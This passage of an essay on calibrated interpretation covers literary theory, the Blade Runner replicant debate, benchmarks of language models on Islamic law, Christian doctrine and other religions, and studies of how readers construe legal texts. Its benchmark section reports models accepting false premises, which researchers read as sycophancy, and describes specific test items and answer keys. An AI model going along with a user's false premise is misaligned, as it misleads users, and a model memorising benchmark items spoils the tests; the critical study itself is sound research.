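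*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity*, which has a hostile chapter on Hirsch's book, quotes his view that an interpretive hypothesis is "ultimately a probability judgment". Readers start with what is likely for a class of works, then revise as they find evidence. Their judgement improves as the class narrows. The blog A Mind for Madness explains this with life expectancy. Women live longer than men on average, but we shouldn't expect a woman with lung cancer to outlive a man who runs Olympic marathons. Similarly, a work's genre makes some readings more likely before anyone has looked at the details.

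For Hirsch, 70% confidence in an interpretation means a 70% chance that the author meant it. A question about the work's meaning becomes a question about what the author meant, so ordinary calibration applies. This is very convenient for anyone who designs tests, which is a reason to be careful. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects mainly that Hirsch never asks whether interpretation can be a science. It argues that he assumes it can, and then describes the author's meaning as fixed and determinate because a science needs such an object. Hirsch's defenders may think this unfair, but people who score language models could easily make the same mistake by assuming that an answer key exists because they need one.

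### Ideal readers and actual ones

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson developed a compromise in the 1990s called hypothetical intentionalism. It holds that a work means what a well-informed audience would most reasonably suppose its author intended, judging by the text, the author's earlier works and what the public knew about the author and the period. Private statements about what the work means don't count, so this view would exclude Eliot's letter about the mermaids. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the audience may prefer the one that makes the work better art.

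On Levinson's theory, 70% confidence in a reading means a 70% chance that an ideal audience would settle on it as the best guess about what the artist intended. Nobody can poll an ideal audience, though a panel of scholars might stand in for it. Noël Carroll, who thinks actual intentions matter, objected that it is strange to look for the best guess about what someone intended and then refuse to look at the best evidence. If a newly discovered diary proved the guess wrong, Levinson would still count the guess as the meaning of the work.

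Stanley Fish went further and denied that the text could settle disputes between readings. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), he describes leaving a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard in 1971. He drew a frame around it and told his next class, who were studying English religious poetry, that it was a religious poem. The students interpreted it without difficulty, reading "Jacobs" as a reference to Jacob's ladder, "Thorne" as the crown of thorns, and "Rosenbaum", German for rose tree, as the Virgin Mary. Fish concluded that readers create the features they find, using strategies they share with their "interpretive community".

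If Fish is right, a model can have only school-relative confidence, with communities of readers as the schools. It could be 90% sure that Marxist critics would connect the green light with class, but not that they are right in any further sense. The blackboard story shows how easily trained readers find what a teacher has told them to look for. It is weaker evidence that no reading is better than another, since the joke depends on our knowing that the "poem" was a reading list. Fish replied that recognising a reading list takes training too, which is true, but the students were still wrong about what he had written on the board.

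In "Robust Relativism" (1976), Joseph Margolis proposed that critics call readings plausible or implausible where "true" and "false" don't fit. Two readings that could not both be true can then both be plausible, but a reading that contradicts plain facts about the work is still ruled out.

Like the Catholic grade "probable", this kind of plausibility is not a probability. If a critic rated a reading's plausibility at 0.8, no set of outcomes could show that the rating was too high, because it doesn't predict how often anything happens. But a model can be calibrated about whether a particular group of critics would accept the reading as plausible.

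### Is Deckard a replicant?

In *Blade Runner* (1982), Harrison Ford plays Rick Deckard, a policeman who hunts replicants, artificial people who are very hard to tell from humans. Viewers have long argued about whether Deckard is a replicant himself, and the film's makers, who have been giving interviews about it for decades, disagree too.

Ridley Scott, the director of *Blade Runner*, has said in several interviews that Deckard is a replicant. BBC News' *Blade Runner riddle solved* (2000) reported one of those interviews as settling the question. But Deckard is human in Philip K. Dick's novel, on which the film is based. When Anderson asked the screenwriter, in *Interview with Hampton Fancher* (1999), whether Deckard was a replicant, Fancher answered "No". He then described the ending of his last draft, which was not used in the film. Deckard sits at a piano and the picture freezes on his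 hand, clawed like the hand of the replicant Roy Batty, so that the audience starts to wonder whether Deckard is one too. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is Deckard a replicant?* (2017), Fancher wanted the question left open, because calling Deckard a replicant "closes the door on the party".

Ford's position is the hardest to establish. Francisco, in *Harrison Ford Finally Settles the Biggest Debate in Sci-Fi History*, cites a journalist's report that when Ford noticed Scott's clues during the shoot, he protested that he thought they had agreed he wasn't a replicant. In 2017 Ford said the audience had needed someone to relate to as a human being. In 2023 he told Esquire, "I always knew that I was a replicant", and added that he had wanted to push back against it, as a replicant would.

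A model should give that remark some weight, but not enough to settle the matter. Suppose it had put 10% on Ford's having privately believed this during the shoot. Suppose also that he would be three times as likely to say "I always knew" if it were true as if he were joking or misremembering. The odds rise from 1 in 9 to 1 in 3:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}$$

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. The model can give a 99% probability that Ford made the statement and only a 25% probability that the statement is true.

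Reasonable figures for the makers might look like this.

| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scott holds that Deckard is a replicant | 99% | His interviews since 2000 |
| Scott already meant this while making the film | 85% | The quarrel with Ford, though Ford suspected that Scott wanted it both ways |
| Fancher first wrote Deckard as human | 90% | His answer in 1999 |
| Fancher wanted some doubt by his last draft | 85% | The piano ending |
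| Ford wanted Deckard to be human during the shoot | 90% | The reported protest and his account in 2017 |
| Ford privately believed that Deckard was a replicant | 25% | His remark in 2023 |

These judgements are rough, but they are about facts, so a production memo or an old letter could prove any of them wrong. None of them is the probability that Deckard is a replicant in the film.

A model's answer about whether Deckard is a replicant in *Blade Runner* must first specify which cut it is about. In the later cuts, Deckard daydreams about a unicorn and then finds an origami unicorn that his colleague Gaff has left outside his flat. This suggests that Gaff knows what is in Deckard's head, just as Deckard knows the implanted memories of the replicant Rachael. The 1982 release has the origami but not the daydream. Rosenbaum's *The Actual Definitive Ultimate Director's Cut* says that even the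 version long sold as the "director's cut" departed from most of Ridley Scott's specifications, although it did include a unicorn shot from an outtake. Scott got the cut he wanted in 2007.

If Scott is the author of that 2007 cut, a follower of Hirsch can be nearly certain that Deckard is a replicant in it, because Scott had said so publicly by then. But Fancher told Anderson that "everybody made that movie". He and his co-writer, David Peoples, each thought for about a year that the other had written the film's voice-over, and Fancher says that neither of them did. If the author is the whole group, there may be no shared intention for a reading to match. A vote wouldn't help, because the result would depend on whether the art director and the supporting cast were included.

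Hirsch's advice to start from the right class doesn't settle the matter either, because *Blade Runner* belongs to two classes. The heroes of detective films are nearly always human, but the film is also adapted from a novel by Dick, who wrote stories such as "Impostor", in which the hero turns out to be a machine.

Wimsatt and Beardsley would have the viewer judge Blade Runner by what is on screen. In one scene Deckard's eyes glow as the replicants' eyes do. Harrison Ford has denied that anyone intended this, and he may have caught some of the light meant for the actress playing Rachael. A follower of Hirsch would learn nothing about the film's meaning from an accident, but Wimsatt and Beardsley would count the glow as evidence because any viewer can see it. Someone judging only by what is on screen might give a 70% probability that Deckard is a replicant in the 2007 cut and 25% in the 1982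 release.

Levinson's audience could use artistic merit to break a tie between readings, but that is disputed too. Francisco finds the replicant version richer because it makes the film a story about identity and memory, and says that without it Deckard is "a guy with weird dreams and a crush on a robot". In 2017, Ford thought the film worked better with a human at its centre. Margolis would allow both readings, which seems the fairest description of how critics treat the film, though it doesn't answer most viewers' question of whether Deckard is a replicant.

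Michael Green, co-writer of the sequel *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), told the Los Angeles Times that the writers had deliberately built the ambiguity into the story. Someone who believes Green and thinks that intention fixes meaning should conclude that the sequel gives no answer. Viewers came out still disagreeing and surer of whatever they had thought before, which delighted Green and is roughly what Fish would have predicted.

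### Models as readers

When a chatbot speaks as a character, readers can ask what a symbol means to that character, as well as what the author meant by it and what it means in the work. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a Khan Academy tutorial in which a chatbot explained that the green light in *The Great Gatsby* "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". They object that it treated an open symbol as settled. But the word "my" shows that the chatbot was speaking as Gatsby. It is much easier to establish what the light means to Gatsby than what it means in the novel, and the text supports the chatbot's answer well enough for at least 90% confidence. The objection does apply if students take Gatsby's view of the light to be its meaning in the novel.

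Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a similar worry about museum chatbots that explain artworks to visitors who might otherwise have thought for themselves. Their paper offers arguments and examples but doesn't estimate how often models do this.

In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), Katherine Thai and Mohit Iyyer compared models with expert readers more directly. They gave models the full text of a literary work, such as *The Great Gatsby*, and a passage of published criticism with a quotation removed. The model had to supply the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than human experts.

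The answer key here is the evidence the critic chose. A model can score well by working out which line of Gatsby a Marxist critic quoted to support an argument, whether or not the critic is right about the novel. If researchers also collected a confidence for each answer, they could measure the model's calibration on that skill. They would need to check by hand the answers marked wrong, though, because a different line may support the critic's point just as well.

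## How well do models know what each religious school holds?

Most of the evidence comes from Islamic law, because its reference books set out the schools' rulings side by side, and researchers can use them as an answer key. By early 2026 the best models could correctly answer almost 90% of multiple-choice questions about a school's law, with four options per question. They were less reliable when answering in their own words, especially if the answer depended on the exact contents of a medieval book.

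### Accuracy in Islamic law

The funeral prayer question comes from FiqhQA, the oldest of the main tests. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship. Atif and colleagues asked each one for all four Sunni schools in English and Arabic, for a total of 960 items. Six models answered in their own words. The best, GPT-4o, is now long out of date. It was fully correct on 46% of the English items and 28% of the Arabic ones. From English to Arabic, its wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%, while its partly correct answers rose from 38% to 53%. The marking was strict, because a model could lose full marks for adding relevant information that the question hadn't asked for.

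In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings but only 37% of Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. They report no such gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in their results it scored 50% on Hanafi rulings and 34% on Maliki ones. Errors in the answer key may also contribute to the gap. The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries, so the Hanafi answers may contain fewer mistakes.

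A newer test doesn't show the same pattern. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Quran, reports of the Prophet, and the law of the four Sunni schools. The legal questions came from an encyclopedia by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. On those questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 89%, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 45%. Random guessing would score 25%. These are the percentages by school for five of the models.

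| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 79.2 |

On this test, GPT-4o scored lowest on the Hanafi school. Most of the gaps between schools are small enough to be due to chance, partly because the test seems to have had fewer questions than reported. Abdelaal and colleagues describe 3,200 scored legal questions, including 780 that compare the schools. But 25 of the 26 models have comparative scores that are multiples of 1/35, which would be extremely unlikely with 780 questions but is certain with 35. The other legal scores are consistent with about 190 questions per school, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

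GPT-4o got 78.5% of these questions right, against 28% fully correct on FiqhQA in Arabic. Guessing explains little of the difference, since a model that could answer 71% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 78.5%. Recognising a ruling is easier than producing one, and multiple choice gives no half marks for an incomplete answer. Chatbots normally answer in their own words, so the FiqhQA format is closer to real use.

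Models do well on legal questions that can be answered by calculation. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance, where fixed rules determine each heir's share. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 both scored above 90%.

Exact knowledge of legal books is harder for models. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) drew 718 items from 38 books by jurists of seven schools: the four Sunni schools, the Zahiris, and two Shia schools, the Ja'fari (or Twelver) and the Zaydi. Of the nine models they tested, GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct when the prompt included a few worked examples.

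That figure gives 13 types of task equal weight, although one type has 5 items and another has 267. GPT-5 got 553 of all 718 items right, or 77%. But the 267 items ask whether a named book covers a topic, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of them right, probably because the answer is nearly always yes. Without those items, GPT-5 got 303 of 451 right, which is 67% again.

GPT-5 scored 78% on explaining the reason for a rule, but only 47% on listing the conditions of a contract and 47% on stating whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion, and whose. A fluent explanation therefore may not be a reliable sign that the details are right. The test is less informative about whether models can distinguish the schools. Only five items require a comparison across schools, and the published example compares Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, his student and a founding figure of the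 same school.

### Who writes and marks the answers

GPT-4o scored highest on FiqhQA, but it also wrote the first drafts of the questions and answers, translated them into English, and marked the models' responses. Native Arabic speakers reviewed the drafts, and human annotators checked a tenth of the marking. In Arabic, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.68 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the marking was probably fair. GPT-4o may still have had an advantage in answering questions it had drafted.

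Abdelaal and colleagues criticise FiqhQA for this circularity, but they themselves used five OpenAI models to extract rulings from al-Jaziri's text, check them and write questions. A Google model scored highest, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards OpenAI's models. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed a sample of 213 questions and approved 207.

An answer key can also be narrower than the school it represents. One item in IslamicLegalBench concerns the *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The key lists six conditions from a manual by al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost marks for adding that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery, conditions that Elmahjub and colleagues classed as fabricated. But both are in the *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual. It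 lists seven conditions on Abu Hanifa's authority, including naming the place of delivery if the goods are costly to transport, and separately requires the goods to be available from the contract until delivery.

Two experts who marked 140 responses for this test agreed fairly well. But both used the same answer key, so their agreement can't show that the key is right.

### When models decline to answer

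Muslim jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues tested whether models would admit they didn't know an answer, using a tenth of FiqhQA, or 48 questions each in Arabic and English. Their basic prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the Arabic questions and got about 1% wrong. In English it declined 20% and got 40% wrong.

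Gemini's knowledge doesn't differ that much between Arabic and English. On the full test, without the warning, it was wrong on 23% of Arabic items and 16% of English ones. The language of the prompt seems to have changed how often it chose to answer far more than its ability to answer correctly. The wording of the warning also had an odd effect on Fanar, a model from Qatar, which declined 25% of the English questions under the basic prompt but only 4% under a stricter one with more threats. The sample is so small that each answer is worth two percentage points, but this is still a large drop, and a stricter warning should have made Fanar decline more often.

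In IslamicLegalBench the leading models declined fewer than 4% of the items. Elmahjub and colleagues call this severe miscalibration, because the models were wrong or incomplete far more often than that. But abstention depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and declining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer if

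$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. A model that was 68% confident in every answer and got 68% right would be perfectly calibrated, and with the 50% threshold it would never decline to answer. Low abstention doesn't show how confident the model was, though it may still be dangerous in religious advice, where a mistake can matter a great deal.

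Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals suggest some awareness of its limits. When the prompt included worked examples, it declined 27 items, 22 of which were about whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion. That was its weakest type of task, with 35% correct.

IslamicLegalBench also includes 51 questions with a false premise. One mislabels a famous Hanafi work as Maliki and asks how it shows typically Maliki ways of organising the law. A good answer would point out the error. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 false premises, GPT-5 accepted 9, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 44.

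Elmahjub and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, but ignorance explains it at least as well. All but six of the 51 questions misstate a book's school, author or date, and a model without that information can't detect the error. The models that accepted more false premises also had lower overall scores (a correlation of -0.87), which fits either explanation. Part of that correlation arises because the overall score includes these questions.

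### Which school does a model assume?

People often ask what Islam says about something without naming a school. If a model then tends to answer from one school, it has a default-school bias. Abdelaal and colleagues looked for this with 800 questions that don't mention a school and have four options, each of them the ruling of a different Sunni school. They treated 25% for each school as neutral and tested departures from it with the chi-squared statistic

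$$\chi^2=\sum_{s=1}^{4}\frac{(n_s-N/4)^2}{N/4}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_s$ is how many of them matched school $s$. A value above 7.8 would normally count as significant. With 26 models, though, one or two would probably pass by luck, so the researchers applied a correction that raises the cut-off to about 15.

They report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, but that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a chi-squared value of 16.06, stayed significant after the correction. Both results can't be true of 800 answers, because GPT-5.1 would have given about 285 Hanbali answers, compared with 200 in an even split. Even if it divided the rest equally among the other schools, its chi-squared value would be 48. With 200 answers, the same shares give 12, which passes the ordinary cut-off but not the corrected one. The bias test therefore probably used about 200 questions,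 in line with the reduced number of legal questions elsewhere in the benchmark.

With 200 answers, an unbiased model would often give one school anywhere between 19% and 31% of them, so most of the reported preferences are weak evidence of bias. They include a Hanafi share of 32% to 33% for Arabic-focused models. Abdelaal and colleagues tentatively attribute this share to training data from the Gulf, where they take Hanafi law to predominate. That explanation is doubtful because four of these five models come from Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which mainly follow the Hanbali school.

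The answer options make the result harder to interpret. One question asks whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option the marriage is valid, and under the other three it is invalid or void. A model that leans towards "invalid" has to choose between three versions of the same answer, so its choice may depend on their wording. A perfectly neutral model would choose each option equally often, and so would answer "valid" a quarter of the time on questions like this.

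It is also unclear why anyone would want an even split. A Maliki who asked 100 questions would get about 25 Maliki rulings and 75 from schools she doesn't follow. Jurists have long worried about people who combine rulings in this way. The classic example is a couple who marry without a guardian, which Hanafis allow, and without witnesses at the contract, which Malikis allow. Neither school accepts a marriage that lacks both. Atif and colleagues note that the schools' followings vary by region, so a default that suits Turkey would be wrong for Morocco. The test also limited each response to a single letter, which left no room for a question about which school the user followed.

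The test detects strong favouritism, which users should know about, but not how firm a preference is. Each model gave one answer per question at a setting that always picks the most probable letter, so a model that gave the Hanafi option a slightly higher probability every time would get the same result as one that gave the other options almost none.

A default can also favour one religion or none. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measured how often models bring religion into everyday ethical advice and found an average score of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked models about converting from one religion to another, then reversed the pair. The models were consistently more positive about some religions than others. The researchers don't call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and in what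 they ask of converts.

### Core and minor Christian doctrines

In a Christian version of the problem, a chatbot answers a Catholic's question as if all Christians were evangelical Protestants. Chao tests for this in FMG-Bench, a benchmark of 120 scenarios that covers 14 models. It also tests whether models speak about each doctrine as firmly as it warrants. It relies on theological triage, a way of ranking doctrines by importance that the Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler popularised in 2004.

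Primary doctrines, such as the Trinity and the resurrection, define historic Christianity. Secondary ones, such as infant baptism, divide churches from each other. Members of the same church can disagree about tertiary ones, such as the order of events at the end of the world. Chao adds a fourth category for pastoral situations, such as abuse or thoughts of self-harm, where safety comes first.

Each response gets a score out of 100. The score is capped at 84 if the model overstates its certainty on a tertiary doctrine, at 74 if it misrepresents a named church on a secondary doctrine, and at 49 if it denies a primary doctrine. The caps depend on how serious the error is in the benchmark's theology, not on how often the model's confident statements are right, so a good score isn't evidence of calibration.

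Treating a core doctrine as optional was one of the most common errors. The judges found it in 54 of 2,198 responses without special instructions and in 38 with them. The opposite error, overstating certainty on minor doctrines, was not among the most common. Chao suggests that training models to avoid giving offence may make them vague about creeds.

Whether hedging is a mistake depends on the question. If a model hedges when asked whether the Trinity is a core Christian belief, it misreports what Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches teach. Hedging may be accurate when the question is whether God is a Trinity, since Jews, Muslims and Jehovah's Witnesses deny it.

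Chao tested four sets of instructions. The first gave no special guidance. The second told the model to reason openly, cite only what it could support, and refer people to human help when necessary. The third added the user's religious preferences, and the fourth also asked the model to compare the views of faithful Christians who disagree. These are the average scores.

| Type of scenario | No guidance | Guided | With preferences | With comparison |
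|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary doctrine | 84.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 84.8 |
| Secondary doctrine | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Tertiary doctrine | 90.1 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| Pastoral situation | 85.7 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.6 |

Chao concludes that comparison helps with secondary doctrines, where models scored 2.2 points higher with the fourth set of instructions than with no guidance. But the fourth set also contains the guidance and preferences from the third, so the difference between the last two columns is a fairer measure of what comparison adds. Adding comparison lowered the score by 3.3 points on primary doctrines, 0.9 on secondary ones, 0.1 on tertiary ones and 2.9 in pastoral situations. Weaker models account for most of the loss. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite lost 8.5 points on average, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, so strong models can apparently describe disagreement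 without losing accuracy.

Three language models scored the responses. To check their scores, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian, an Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor and a Pentecostal chaplain. The paper calls this check calibration, meaning agreement between markers. The simulated reviewers gave lower scores than the judges in 92% of cases, by 6.5 points for responses without guidance, 9.0 for guided ones and 12.3 for those with comparison. If those gaps held across the whole test, the benefit of guidance would shrink from 4.0 points to about 1.5, and responses with comparison would score worse than those without guidance.

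That check is weak because all five reviewers are GPT-5.4 in different roles, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the 14 models tested. The reviewers' close agreement may only mean that GPT-5.4 is consistent. Chao planned a review by ministers, theologians or chaplains and treats the exact scores as provisional until then.

The three levels are also a Protestant way of organising doctrine, as Chao acknowledges. The benchmark ranks ordination and the sacraments as secondary, but Catholics and Orthodox Christians consider them essential to what the Church is. The benchmark adjusts its marking when a scenario involves one of those churches, so a model loses marks for telling a Catholic that the priesthood is a matter of private opinion. This makes the test fairer, but a Catholic designing it would probably have ranked the doctrines differently.

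### Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist texts

Research on other traditions has produced useful materials, but less evidence of whether models know what each school holds. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether AI advice supports the user's professed faith, includes 48 Jewish scenarios. It bases them on *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century book of ethical guidance, on the grounds that no law code could give accurate verdicts without its commentaries. Where there is a genuine dispute, the benchmark defers to the user's own rabbi. That is sensible advice, but it leaves untested how well a model can report the dispute.

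*Selective Reception* (2026) shows how hard such a test would be to mark. Models read later commentaries on the mystical passages of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, and extracted claims about how each commentator linked God's attributes to the *sefirot*, the ten divine emanations of Jewish mysticism. Two scholars of the tradition agreed only weakly about which extracted claims were correct, because even telling "identifies" from "associates" takes interpretation. On the claims where the scholars did agree, Claude Opus 4.6 matched their verdicts moderately well and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly at all. All the reported scores rely on Gemini as the judge, so the researchers use them only to compare systems with each other.

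For Hinduism, the evidence about which schools models favour by default comes from users' impressions. Participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) felt that models favoured devotional traditions, in which the worshipper and God are distinct, over Advaita, the school that holds the self and ultimate reality to be one. The study did not count answers by school. *Darshana Graph* (2026) would make a count possible. It lines up the same Sanskrit verses with commentaries by the Advaita philosopher Shankara and rivals such as Ramanuja and Madhva. Researchers could ask a model how each philosopher read a verse and check its answer against the commentary.

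*PaliBench* (2026) similarly tests translations of early Buddhist scriptures by comparing a model's version with several scholarly ones instead of treating any one as correct. On more than 93% of passages, the best of the ten models tested differed from the human translations no more than they normally differ from each other. A model can pass this test without knowing how Theravada and Zen Buddhists disagree about what a passage teaches.

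None of these results come from the newest models, which may well do better. The most recent models in the four main benchmarks are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but on general beliefs about the world rather than religious doctrine.

### From accuracy to calibration

FiqhQA, IslamicLegalBench, IslamicMMLU and FMG-Bench don't collect a probability with each answer, so they can't measure calibration. The nearest evidence is from *MSQA* (2026), which asked models for their confidence on culturally specific questions in several languages. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of 0.34, which is high, though the researchers call it reasonable. Qwen3-Next had an error of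 0.68. Models may be similarly overconfident about the less documented schools, but this would need to be tested.

On multiple-choice tests, researchers can also use the token probabilities of the answer letters. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) did this for two models. Qwen gave its answer a probability above 99% on 54.6% of the Arabic questions, but only 52% of those answers were right. A method called temperature scaling removed most of the error. It divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each option by a constant $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

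$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Researchers choose $T$ on one half of the questions and test it on the other half. For Qwen in Arabic, $T$ was 10.9. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 99.9999% and splits the rest equally among the other three, $T=10$ lowers that probability to about 60%. The model's first choice stays the same, so the method improves the calibration of its confidence but not the accuracy of its answers.

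The same method would work on the questions in IslamicMMLU that name a school, but a single $T$ for all four schools could leave a model overconfident about some schools and underconfident about others, even when its overall ECE is low. For example, on FiqhQA in English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings, 49% of Hanbali, 41% of Shafi'i and 37% of Maliki. If it had given every answer 46% confidence, its average confidence would have matched its overall accuracy, and its ECE would have been almost zero. Yet it would have been underconfident by 10 points about the Hanafi school and overconfident by 9 about the Maliki school. A Maliki user would have trusted it too much, and only a separate score for each school would have revealed that.

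## Do people and models know how others read a legal text?

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by its ordinary meaning, which is roughly what its words would communicate to ordinary people. Part of legal interpretation then becomes estimating how many people would read the words the same way. Researchers can check such estimates by asking people, for example, whether they would call a canoe a vehicle, to find out whether most English speakers would. In studies of disputed language, both laypeople and judges have overestimated how many others share their reading. Language models of the GPT-4 generation predicted people's readings moderately well at best and often changed their answers when researchers reworded the question.

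### The ordinary reader

Tobia quotes an 1899 essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote that judges do not inquire into what the legislature meant but "ask only what the statute means". Ordinary meaning is therefore closer to Wimsatt and Beardsley's view of poems than to Hirsch's. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more practical suggestion from Chief Justice John Roberts, who said during oral argument that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) also surveyed people, recruiting 4,500 of them and a sample of law students to test whether ordinary readers follow the linguistic rules of thumb that judges apply to statutes.

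A poll alone would not decide a case. Suppose 55 of 100 readers call a canoe a vehicle. That is the majority reading, but a court may also have to decide whether the word "vehicle" is clear, and a 55-45 split suggests that it isn't. Courts have no agreed percentage for deciding what a word means or whether it is clear.

A judge who overestimates how much readers agree on a contract's meaning will call too many disputed terms clear. This matters because a judge who finds a written contract clear will usually refuse to hear evidence that the parties had agreed on something different. If she finds it ambiguous, she can admit that evidence, and in insurance cases she normally resolves the ambiguity against the insurer.

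Judges usually consult dictionaries, and sometimes large collections of recorded usage, instead of polling people. Tobia tested how well those tools work. He recruited 206 people online and divided them into three groups. One group answered whether each of ten things was a vehicle. The other two answered the same questions about an "ailac", an invented word, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about vehicles. One worked from a dictionary definition of "vehicle" and the other from examples of how news sites use the word.

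Further experiments included law students and judges. People who used dictionaries or usage data reached a different verdict from ordinary readers in 20% to 35% of cases on average, and on the hardest items 80% to 100% of them did. Laypeople, students and judges gave very similar answers, but each group was divided over the canoe.

The airplane result is the most relevant to language models. Some modern collections of English contain no example of anyone calling an airplane a vehicle, yet most people in all three groups classified it as one. How often people use a word for something is therefore a poor guide to whether they would accept that word for it. A model that had learned the recorded usage perfectly could still misjudge how readers understand the word.

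### False consensus

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call false consensus. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) tested for this bias in how people read insurance policies. It used two stories, each about a term that courts had interpreted differently. In one, workers who test sandblasters fall ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the reader decides whether "pollution" caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski lodge shakes a nearby house, and the reader decides whether "earth movement" caused the damage.

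The researchers gave one story to each of 120 people queueing at a concession stand in a park and 64 state and federal judges at a conference. After answering, each person estimated how many of 100 others would give the same answer. The table shows percentages, and the judges' estimates in it are about other judges.

| Answer | Laypeople who gave it | Their estimate | Judges who gave it | Their estimate |
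|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45 | 61 | 12 | 70 |
| Pollution: no | 42 | 63 | 61 | 69 |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13 | 38 | 27 | 77 |
| Earth movement: yes | 40 | 67 | 23 | 71 |
| Earth movement: no | 40 | 63 | 71 | 73 |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 20 | 37 | 6 | 79 |

On average, laypeople overestimated agreement by 19 points in the pollution story and 24 in the other. Judges overestimated agreement among judges by 26 points in the pollution story and 15 in the other. Some rows are based on very few people, such as the four judges who answered yes about pollution, but the average overestimate was clearly above zero in every case. Laypeople answered similarly whether "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay or that it didn't, so sympathy for policyholders doesn't explain the result.

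Judges also made separate estimates for laypeople, which were 17 and 22 points too high. Most judges answered no to both stories, while laypeople split almost evenly. A judge who took her colleagues' agreement as evidence of ordinary meaning would have been wrong about how laypeople understood the text.

Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat conflicting decisions by other courts as evidence that a term is ambiguous. An Ohio appeals court had gone further in 1934, holding that once courts in many places have read a clause in conflicting ways, its ambiguity "ceases to be an open" question. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to follow that reasoning in a case about fumes from a leaking furnace. The subtitle of Garner's *Ambiguity in Law* states the usual objection, that ambiguity is "not established by disagreement alone". This objection is strong when the disagreement is between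 the two parties to a lawsuit, who always disagree, but weaker when it is among judges who have nothing to gain from either reading.

Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the experiment with 1,380 online recruits and 46 insurance scenarios. Each scenario had a version that the researchers thought the policy clearly covered, one they thought it clearly didn't, and one they expected to divide readers. In one scenario, Tom has insurance for "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the disputed version, a strong wind drives waves from a lake into his house, so his coverage depends on whether the waves' damage is "from" the wind. People overestimated agreement on the disputed versions by an average of 15 points.

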